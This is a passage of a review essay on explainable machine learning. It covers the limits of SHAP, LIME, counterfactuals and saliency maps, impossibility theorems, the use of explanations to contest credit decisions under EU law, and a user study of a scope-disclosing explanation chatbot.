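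The objection weakens the verdict on guided backpropagation more than it weakens the idea behind the tests. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores the model, but they worry that, on well-designed tasks, methods pass the test too easily for it to separate good ones from bad. They examined only the random-weights test, not the shuffled-labels test.

The tests have since become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to maps from the new network it introduced, and the maps changed considerably, as they should. Passing is now a minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that a map is right.

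### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They described disagreement as different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

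Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement for six methods on four datasets. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* also requires each shared feature to be in the same position. Results varied widely with the type of data:

- For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
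- For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.
- For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both worked with patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which work with pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of the higher scores mean little. Feature agreement on COMPAS compared lists of the top five of seven features, and any two such lists share at least three, so the score could not have been below 0.6.

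In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants thought 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they settled such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or admitted to having no answer.

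Later work explains much of the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Han and Lakkaraju, who worked on both papers, attribute it to the methods' different neighbourhoods and losses. On that view, slopes of 12.5 and 5 for lender B don't conflict, and a practitioner should decide which cases matter before choosing a method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. That may suit a developer who wants a model that is easier to approximate. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods with similar neighbourhoods can agree and both be wrong about a case outside those neighbourhoods.

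### The same model with age in brackets

A single method can also explain the same prediction differently depending on how a feature is represented. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age had a SHAP value of 0.99 and was the most important feature. When the researchers grouped age into 12 equal brackets for the explanation, without changing the model or the SHAP software, the value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

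This happens because SHAP compares a person with the rest of the population. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender whose applicants are rarely as young as 30. An age of 30 is unusual among these applicants, but "under 50" is typical, so age seems to matter less once it is grouped.

In further experiments, retraining the model on grouped ages shifted the rank of age by as many as 20 places for some people. This is weaker evidence against SHAP, because a retrained model may use age differently, in which case the explanation ought to change. The result for the fixed model is more worrying, since putting ages into brackets is an ordinary step that an analyst might not think to report. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

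### Must an explanation be wrong?

These findings support Rudin's premise that an explanation simpler than its model must depart from it somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar point when they introduced LIME, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. Rudin goes much further, arguing that people can't trust such an explanation or the model behind it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a defendant or patient can't know whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Rudin therefore argues that developers should use a model that people can read directly where the stakes are high.

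Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Models that predict re-arrest usually depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A surrogate that used race could match such a model's predictions well and suggest that the model predicts arrest because a person is black, even if race was never an input. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. A surrogate limited to the original model's inputs would avoid this error, but it could still produce similar outputs through different calculations.

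An explanation may also be correct but give too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither shows why the network would choose one label over the other.

The 90% argument is weak because it assumes that nobody can tell where the errors are. Lender B's line is reliable from 1 to 3 loans and useless at 0. A reader who knows the range can use the line within it and ignore it elsewhere. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes this its main reply to Rudin, arguing that simplification doesn't harm understanding as long as people know where the explanation departs from the model. But a standard LIME or SHAP chart doesn't mark that range. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that fitting LIME's simple model introduces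 uncertainty of its own, which a bare list of coefficients doesn't show either. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against explanations as people usually receive them than against explanations in principle.

### Explanations as idealisations

Philosophers have offered a broader defence. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) replies to what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, a method like LIME only rationalises a decision, because its simple model runs a different algorithm from the original and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they matter, since scientific models also contain *idealisations*, deliberate distortions that make a subject easier to grasp. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they had no size, yet people learn a great deal about gases from it.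 If LIME's simple model idealises the original in the same way, it can give real understanding without matching the original perfectly. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) had drawn a similar parallel with scientific models.

The comparison works only if the distortion is a good one. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract that makes the same case, says that explanations serve as idealised representations "when things go well". Sullivan (2024) agrees in *SIDEs* that scientific models needn't be strictly true, and asks how to separate useful idealisations from deceptive ones. One of her examples is a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed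 the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

The same test applies to lender B. The slope of 12.5 is a harmless simplification for someone who wonders whether a third loan would raise the score, because it gets the direction right, but it gives the wrong direction for someone who plans to close both loans. Whether an idealisation is acceptable depends on the question, so we can't use Fleisher's defence to justify an explanation until we know what the explanation is for.

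### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations to statistics in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. An explanation reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, just as a statistic such as an average reduces a large dataset. A statistic can leave out most of the data without being wrong, but it needs an *interpretation*, meaning a clear relationship to a question that people actually ask.

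By this standard, counterfactual explanations and anchors do well. A counterfactual shows what would need to change to get a different prediction, and it clearly covers only one case. Attributions do badly. They are supposed to show which features are important, but different methods give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the same idea.

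Bordt and colleagues accept a second way to justify a definition, which is to list the properties it should have and prove that only one candidate has them all. A defender of SHAP could cite Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which has this form, but such an argument is only as strong as the reasons for requiring those properties.

Even a clear interpretation doesn't prevent mistakes. Scientists often misread a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, though statisticians have warned against this for decades. Bordt and colleagues conclude that most explanations other than counterfactuals will mainly help experts. They also regard the resemblance between algorithmic and human explanations as superficial, whereas Miller expects people to want the same kind of explanation from a machine as from each other. Both could be right if people want a kind of explanation that a statistic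 can't provide.

### Where the two sides differ

Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanations partly agree. Rudin proposes renaming many explanations "summary statistics" of predictions, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' position. Fleisher grants that developers have strong reason to choose a readable model when it is equally accurate.

Rudin and Fleisher disagree partly about how often a problem needs a black box. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that did, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice and finance. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. Fleisher points to image recognition, translation and games,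 where many developers think neural networks have a large advantage. These claims are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of data.

Rudin, Fleisher, and Bordt and colleagues differ more fundamentally over what an explanation must do. Rudin has in mind a judge or defendant who needs the actual reasons for one decision, and an approximation may give that person the wrong reasons without any sign of the error. Fleisher and Bordt and colleagues have in mind someone trying to learn about a model, who can compare several summaries and tolerate known errors. An engineer who uses LIME to find that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can confirm it by deleting the word and running the classifier again, but a defendant usually can't run the model.

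Large language models have made Rudin's remedy harder to apply. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticisms but observes that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli goes too far in saying that LIME and SHAP have no formal relationship to the model, since SHAP values add up to its output and LIME minimises a measured distance from it. The paper instead proposes that experts write down in advance which facts bear on a decision and how they are related, as a network of probabilities. The language model would only extract those facts from documents, and the network would handle the inference, which people could inspect. Translating text into the network's variables would still depend on a black box, however, and Leonelli considers it the least certain part of the design.

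## How much can one explanation reveal about the model's other decisions?

People often use the explanation of one decision to predict what the model would do in other cases, such as the same applicant with one fewer loan. Even an explanation that is exactly right about the original decision may not support such predictions.

Lenders A and B both give 50 points to the applicant who has two loans and pays on time. The average score is 40 at both, and the SHAP values are −5 for the loans and +15 for the payment record at both. These are their scores for applicants who pay on time:

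| | 0 loans | 1 loan | 2 loans | 3 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Lender B | 55 | 45 | 50 | 70 |

A third loan lowers the applicant's score to 40 at lender A and raises it to 70 at lender B. If approval requires 60 points, the applicant needs one fewer loan at lender A and one more at lender B.

Each type of explanation rules out some possible lenders and leaves others:

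- **SHAP values.** Suppose the applicant knows that the points for loans and payment record simply add up. The +15 then puts the average score of punctual applicants at 55, so the four scores in the row add up to 220 and the three unknown ones to 170. Both lenders fit, as does any other lender with the same total.
- **Counterfactual.** "One loan fewer would be enough" rules out lender B. It leaves open what happens with no loans or with three.
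- **Anchor.** "Applicants with two or more loans don't get approval" holds without exception at lender A but only three times out of four at lender B, so the rule and its precision together separate the two.
- **ICE curve.** The curve for loans is the whole row, so it settles every question about this applicant's loans. It shows nothing about applicants who miss payments.

The example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove a general result. Anyone can build such a pair by choosing lender B's points to match lender A's SHAP values, and real lenders might never differ in this way. Two sets of theorems address the general case.

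### What counts as informative

Günther and colleagues start from what the reader already knows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that the reader considers possible, for example all decision trees. The reader sees the prediction of the actual model *f* for a case $x_0$, and then an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$. Each step may shrink the set:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

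$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

The first set contains the models that agree with the prediction, and the second contains those that also produce the same explanation. An explanation is *non-trivial* if the second set is smaller, meaning that the explanation rules out at least one model.

That standard is so low that even a useless explanation, such as the gradient of a decision tree, can meet it. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out only the trees that have a cut-off at exactly this applicant's income or age.

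Günther and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. Draw a random sample *S* of *n* other cases, and list every pattern of predictions that the models in each set could produce on it. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that the list gets shorter:

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

If an explanation is uninformative, then for any finite set of other cases, every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative, for example if it merely repeats the prediction.

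An informative explanation can still be useless for a particular question. The SHAP values of −5 and +15 are informative about a lender with only eight possible scores because they rule out many tables, but they don't show whether a third loan would raise or lower the score. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

### When explanations become informative

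Across the theorems, explanations are uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complicated, but most become informative when the reader knows a limit on its complexity. The limit could be on a tree's *depth*, the largest number of tests it applies to any case, or on steepness, how fast the output can change as the features change.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
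| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the gradient changes; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
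| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with limited steepness, if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising. Features don't interact in such a model, so each SHAP value is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average contribution. Günther and colleagues call this the prime example of a setting where SHAP should succeed. Yet knowing exactly what one income contributes to the model's output needn't narrow down what any other income would contribute.

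An anchor with 99% precision is also uninformative for deep trees, because any case the reader asks about could be an exception. A perfect anchor tells the reader the decision for a whole region of cases. The nearest counterfactual does the same, since every case closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. But in practice, programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, so the one they find may not be the nearest.

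### Why SHAP values rule out so little

The proof for SHAP and deep trees works by editing the model. Suppose a lender uses a tree *f*, and let *g* be any other tree that gives our applicant the same score. If the features are continuous, such as exact income, then almost certainly nobody on a given finite list of other applicants has the same value as our applicant for any feature.

SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. We can therefore draw a tiny box around each person on the list, small enough to exclude all of the applicant's values, and change *f* inside the box to match *g*'s score for that person. Adjusting *f* slightly elsewhere keeps the average the same. The edited tree then gives the applicant the same SHAP values as *f* and everyone on the list the same predictions as *g*. Since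 *g* could be any tree that agrees with *f* on the applicant, the applicant's SHAP values don't rule out any pattern of predictions for the people on the list.

Limiting the tree's depth prevents this trick because each box needs extra questions. A tree of depth *K* has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so a long enough list uses them all and leaves no freedom to also match the SHAP values.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explained cases, although for anchors this is only true if the rules don't overlap. Analysts who average SHAP values over many cases to describe a whole model therefore need some further assumption about that model.

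### When an attribution is no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine one question about a model at a time, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases near the case being explained. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline average. It is linear if, when features don't interact, it gives each feature the number it would get on its own.

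The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model. *Specificity* is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance of correctly switching to the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

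$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1, and the two lenders show why nobody can do better. Someone who sees only −5 and +15 has to guess whether a third loan would lower the score, as at lender A, or raise it, as at lender B. If they guess "lower" with probability *q*, they are right about lender A with probability *q* and about lender B with probability 1 − *q*, so the sum is 1 whatever rule they follow. The proof constructs such a pair for every attribution and every two behaviours by adjusting the model far from the case being explained until it produces the given attribution.

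Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear attributions can fail on the specific question a user asks about inputs close to the case, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guaranteed a failure only in some neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues, who include anchors and counterfactuals, show instead that an explanation may support no certain conclusion about any finite sample.

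Bilodeau and colleagues recommend gradients for very small changes, while Günther and colleagues call them uninformative for differentiable functions. Both are right, because a gradient is accurate for small enough changes, but the reader can't know how small the changes must be unless something limits how fast the gradient itself changes.

### Do trained models behave this badly?

Both theorems give models that nobody would train the same weight as sensible ones, because Günther and colleagues rule out a model only if it is certainly incompatible with the explanation. A reader who thinks most lenders' models are fairly smooth could still reasonably learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work.

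Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence about ordinary models. When they drew simple one-feature models at random, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether each attribution could predict which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all.

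SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. So the problem extends beyond contrived models, but it is worse for some methods than others. The tests used small networks and local questions, which suit local methods, and the results don't show how SHAP would do with the tree-based models that many analysts use for tabular data.

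Günther and colleagues' theorems apply more narrowly than their summary might suggest. They cover tabular data and don't settle whether the same results hold for text, images or language models. Most also assume that features vary continuously. Lenders record many features as counts or categories, and the editing trick is harder when thousands of applicants share a value such as "two loans".

The theorems matter little for debugging and exploration, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. A developer needs only a good lead, since they can test it by running the model again on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues generally recommend this kind of direct testing. They prove that repeated runs can detect whether a model responds to a feature, provided there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. In their example, checking ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs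 to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A single feature with few values takes far fewer runs. Anyone who can enter 0, 1 and 3 loans into a lender's model can get the whole row in three runs.

### What extra information adds

An explanation can also be more useful if the reader knows something about the whole model. If lender A adds that every loan changes the score by the same amount, the applicant can work out from the −5 that this amount is −10, which rules out lender B.

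However, the extra information must suit the explanation. A limit on steepness makes counterfactuals informative if their scores are included, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP under such a limit. Sometimes the extra information answers the question by itself. If lender A discloses that one loan never moves the score by more than 10 points, the applicant knows that a third loan would leave the score between 40 and 60, and the SHAP values don't narrow that range.

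The reader also has to be able to trust the extra information. A data scientist can look up the depth of a decision tree, but a rejected applicant has to rely on what the lender says.

### Explaining a decision to someone who disputes it

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. Developers who debug a model, or a company that builds a diagnostic tool with doctors, want the most revealing explanation they can get. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose one that makes the decision hard to challenge.

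A bank can choose among several correct explanations, so it can withhold information about its model without lying. Lender B could describe the effect of loans with a positive slope fitted to nearby cases or with the SHAP value of −5. If it doesn't want to reveal that a third loan raises the score, it can publish the −5.

Günther and colleagues show that when two features always have the same value, SHAP still runs the model on combinations where they differ. A dishonest lender could therefore manipulate the SHAP values by changing the model's output for those combinations, without changing any real applicant's score.

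Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking the explanations would solve this. An examiner with limited access can at best confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that if society is unwilling to trust a black box's owner with any discretion, the only solution is to forbid the black box, which Rudin also recommends, but for different reasons. Their conclusion is strongest for a lender with something to hide, whereas the informativeness theorems apply even to an honest lender that gives the best explanation it can.

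### What would show that a decision is wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things a rejected applicant might want. An applicant seeking *recourse* accepts the decision and asks what to do differently, such as closing a loan. An applicant seeking *contestation* claims the decision is wrong as it stands and asks for it to be reversed.

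They define two ways for a decision to be wrong by the lender's own standards. It is *normatively* wrong if it misjudges the person, for example by refusing someone who would have repaid. It is *epistemically* wrong if it doesn't match what the person's features justify. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and the lender accepts anyone above a threshold τ, then a refusal is epistemically wrong when *p*(*x*) > τ. A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, since some people with poor records do repay.

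Explanations are supposed to help people notice when a model clashes with common sense. For example, Lender B's applicant might learn that a third loan would bring approval, and object that more debt shouldn't make anyone a better risk. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if this intuition is correct, the clash shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. Lender B could reply that it is right to refuse people with two loans and wrong to approve people with three. The same holds for a counterfactual that contradicts the rule that similar people should get similar decisions, and for an anchor that contradicts a sound reason for approval. A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign shows even less, only that an estimated probability is off somewhere nearby, which may not affect anyone's decision.

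They propose three better kinds of evidence:

- **Wrong data.** Suppose lender A's records show two loans but the applicant has already closed one. The correct score is 60, and by its own rules lender A should approve the loan. At lender B the corrected score would be 45 and the refusal would stand. To find out, the applicant must see the recorded data and be able to try other inputs.
- **Equally good models that disagree.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, and different choices give models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 30% of such models approve an applicant and 70% refuse, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that person.
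- **Evidence the model never used.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating could produce dated drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it.

Wrong data is the most convincing of the three, because the lender can't reject the correction without rejecting its own model. The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because the 30% describes how the lender picks a model. If the applicant really is a bad risk, the 30% of models that approve are mistaken. Disagreement justifies reviewing the case, but not reversing the decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a related limit on explanations from the existence of such rival models, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

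Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct decision. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the sides are opponents, and they set aside objections to the lender's standards, such as claims of discrimination. An explanation may be more useful for raising those objections. A customer who learns that a lender penalises a neighbourhood has grounds for complaint even if the penalty predicts defaults accurately.

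### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A credit score can itself count as the automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied Article 22 in the 2023 SCHUFA case to scores on which a third party "draws strongly".

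The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores to check them against.

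The CJEU held that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the company must meet it even if its model is complex. If the company claims a trade secret is at stake, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

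The court added that, for a credit profile like this one, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That resembles the counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but the wording could also cover an ICE curve or a set of trial inputs. How much the applicant learns depends on which of these the lender provides. A single counterfactual that may not be the nearest can be true and still reveal nothing certain about other cases, whereas lender A's full row of scores would answer all of the applicant's questions about loans. LIME may also not satisfy the words "actually applied", because its coefficients belong to a substitute model, though the ruling doesn't discuss particular methods.

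The CJEU ruling describes the main purpose of the right to an explanation as enabling people to contest decisions, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations are inadequate for that. In their reading, the GDPR already gives people some claim to better evidence. The right to express one's view would include presenting new facts, and the right to an explanation could extend to trying out inputs and learning how far equally good models disagree. The ruling supports part of this by confirming a separate right to check that one's personal data are correct. However, no ruling they cite requires a lender to train alternative models and report their predictions.

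Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", even if a human took part in the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses whose rules are postponed to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether the delay also affects Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining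 those systems were among those postponed.

The GDPR may change as well. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, says the European Commission wants to replace the general ban on fully automated decisions with looser rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council of member states appears to drop that change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted on 1 July that the GDPR amendments still had to go through the legislative process.

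## What do people wrongly conclude from an explanation?

People often use an explanation to answer questions outside its *scope*, the set of questions it can answer correctly, and a chart rarely shows the limits of its scope. A lender could therefore meet every legal duty to explain its decisions and still leave applicants with false beliefs.

### Nine readers and three explanations

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The interviews were about Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had given Alex a score of 31, and approval required 50. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: SHAP values, a counterfactual and ICE curves. After two minutes with each one, they answered four questions using only that explanation:

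- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did Alex's current value for a certain feature help or hurt the score?
- If that value increased and everything else stayed the same, would the score rise or fall?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

None of the explanations answers all four questions. SHAP values answer the first two, ICE curves the last two, and a counterfactual only the last.

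Participants generally found the answer when an explanation contained it, but they rarely noticed when it was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that assumption.

| Explanation | What participants tried to infer | Their assumption | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Whether increasing a feature would raise the score | A contribution's sign and size show the effect of changing the feature | 4 of 9 |
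| SHAP values | What Alex should change | The signs show which way to move each feature | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | The features in the smallest change are the most important | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a current value helped or hurt | The direction of the change reveals it | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most | The steepest or largest curve belongs to the most important feature | 9 of 9 |
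| ICE curves | Whether a current value helped or hurt | Its position on the curve reveals it | 6 of 9 |
| ICE curves | What would happen to other applicants | The same trends apply to everyone | 9 of 9 |

### Testing the inferences on the two lenders

One participant said that three of Alex's features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". The example of lenders A and B shows why this reasoning fails. The SHAP value for our applicant's loans is −5 at both lenders. If the applicant concludes that they need more loans and takes out a third, this helps at lender B but hurts at lender A.

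The opposite reading, that the applicant should have fewer loans, is no safer, because closing a loan helps at lender A but hurts at lender B. The −5 is measured against the average applicant, not against the same applicant with one loan or three, so any rule that turns it into "more" or "fewer" will give bad advice at one of the lenders.

Counterfactuals can mislead in a similar way. Suppose lender A required 70 points, and an applicant with one loan who pays on time scored 60. The smallest change that would get the applicant approved is closing the loan, so the applicant may conclude that the loan lowered the score. But its SHAP value is +5, because one loan is fewer than the average of 1.5. The applicant may also conclude that loans matter more than the payment record, even though the payment record has a SHAP value of +15. The payment record is missing from the counterfactual only because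 it can't get any better.

Ranking features by their ICE curves is less clearly a mistake. For lender A's applicant with two loans, the curves for loans and payment record both span 30 points, which suggests that the two features have equal impact, while their SHAP values are −5 and +15. If "impact" means how far a feature could move the score, the two are equal. The researchers meant the feature's contribution to the current score, and their question did ask about the impact on Alex getting a 31, but a lay reader could easily miss the difference. All nine participants may therefore have made this inference partly because "impact" is ambiguous.

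Someone who assumes that one applicant's curve applies to everyone happens to get the right shape at lenders A and B, where the effect of a loan doesn't depend on the payment record. The same assumption would be badly wrong in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, where the same feature raised the outcome for half the cases and lowered it for the rest.

### Why more explanations didn't help

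Together, the three explanations answer all four questions, so the researchers put them side by side on a dashboard. Participants tended to choose a favourite and use it for everything. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP values seemed to match that ranking, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't understand the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart and relied on the ICE curves alone.

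Participants then chose one explanation to discuss with a chatbot. A language model interpreted each question, chose a suitable explanation method, ran it on the neural network and presented the result. The answers were relevant, but the chatbot never pointed out that a participant's earlier conclusion didn't follow from the explanation they had seen. One participant found it "very confusing" that the global ranking of features differed from Alex's. Another read about SHAP values and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

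The researchers call such explanations *leaky*, after leaky abstractions in software. A programmer can use an abstraction without knowing how it works until a problem arises that only the hidden details can explain. Similarly, a reader can use SHAP values to see what contributed to a score without knowing how the method works. But the reader needs to know that the values are relative to an average before deciding whether they also show what to change.

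### A remedy in two parts

The researchers then revised the chatbot, which gives the paper its name. It compares each question with a written description of the current explanation's purpose, method and limits. If the question is outside the explanation's scope, the chatbot responds in two parts:

1. **Scope disclosure.** It tells the user that the current explanation can't answer the question, and why. For example, an ICE curve varies one feature while holding the others fixed, so it doesn't measure how much that feature contributed to the current score.
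2. **Routing.** It then presents an explanation that can answer the question, such as SHAP values, and describes why this one is suitable.

The idea comes from research on how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone often isn't enough, and texts work better if they also name the mistaken belief and explain why it is wrong.

To test the remedy, the researchers recruited 320 people online and kept 316 after attention checks. Each person saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, another also had a chatbot limited to scope disclosure, and a third had the full chatbot. Everyone practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each.

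All groups then took a test on two new applicants without the chatbot. Four of the ten questions were answerable from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that people recognised:

| | SHAP values | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
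| With scope disclosure | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With scope disclosure and routing | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The 28.7% score on the unanswerable questions about SHAP values is barely above chance. Each question had three or four options, so someone choosing at random would have scored about 28%. The score was this low even though the introduction had told every group that the test was about whether the chart gave enough information.

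For SHAP values, the chatbot groups' accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 79.2% with scope disclosure and 80.4% with the full chatbot, so they didn't improve just by answering "cannot tell" to everything. However, people who received scope disclosure without the full chatbot rated the SHAP explanation as less detailed than people who saw only the explanation, perhaps because they had learned how much was missing. The full chatbot avoided most of this drop.

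### How far the result carries

The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers gave the chatbot a list of misreadings from the interviews and tested people on the same kinds of misreading. They also told people in the chatbot groups to look for what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions close to those on the test. A bank's customer wouldn't get these instructions. People took the test immediately afterward, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others.

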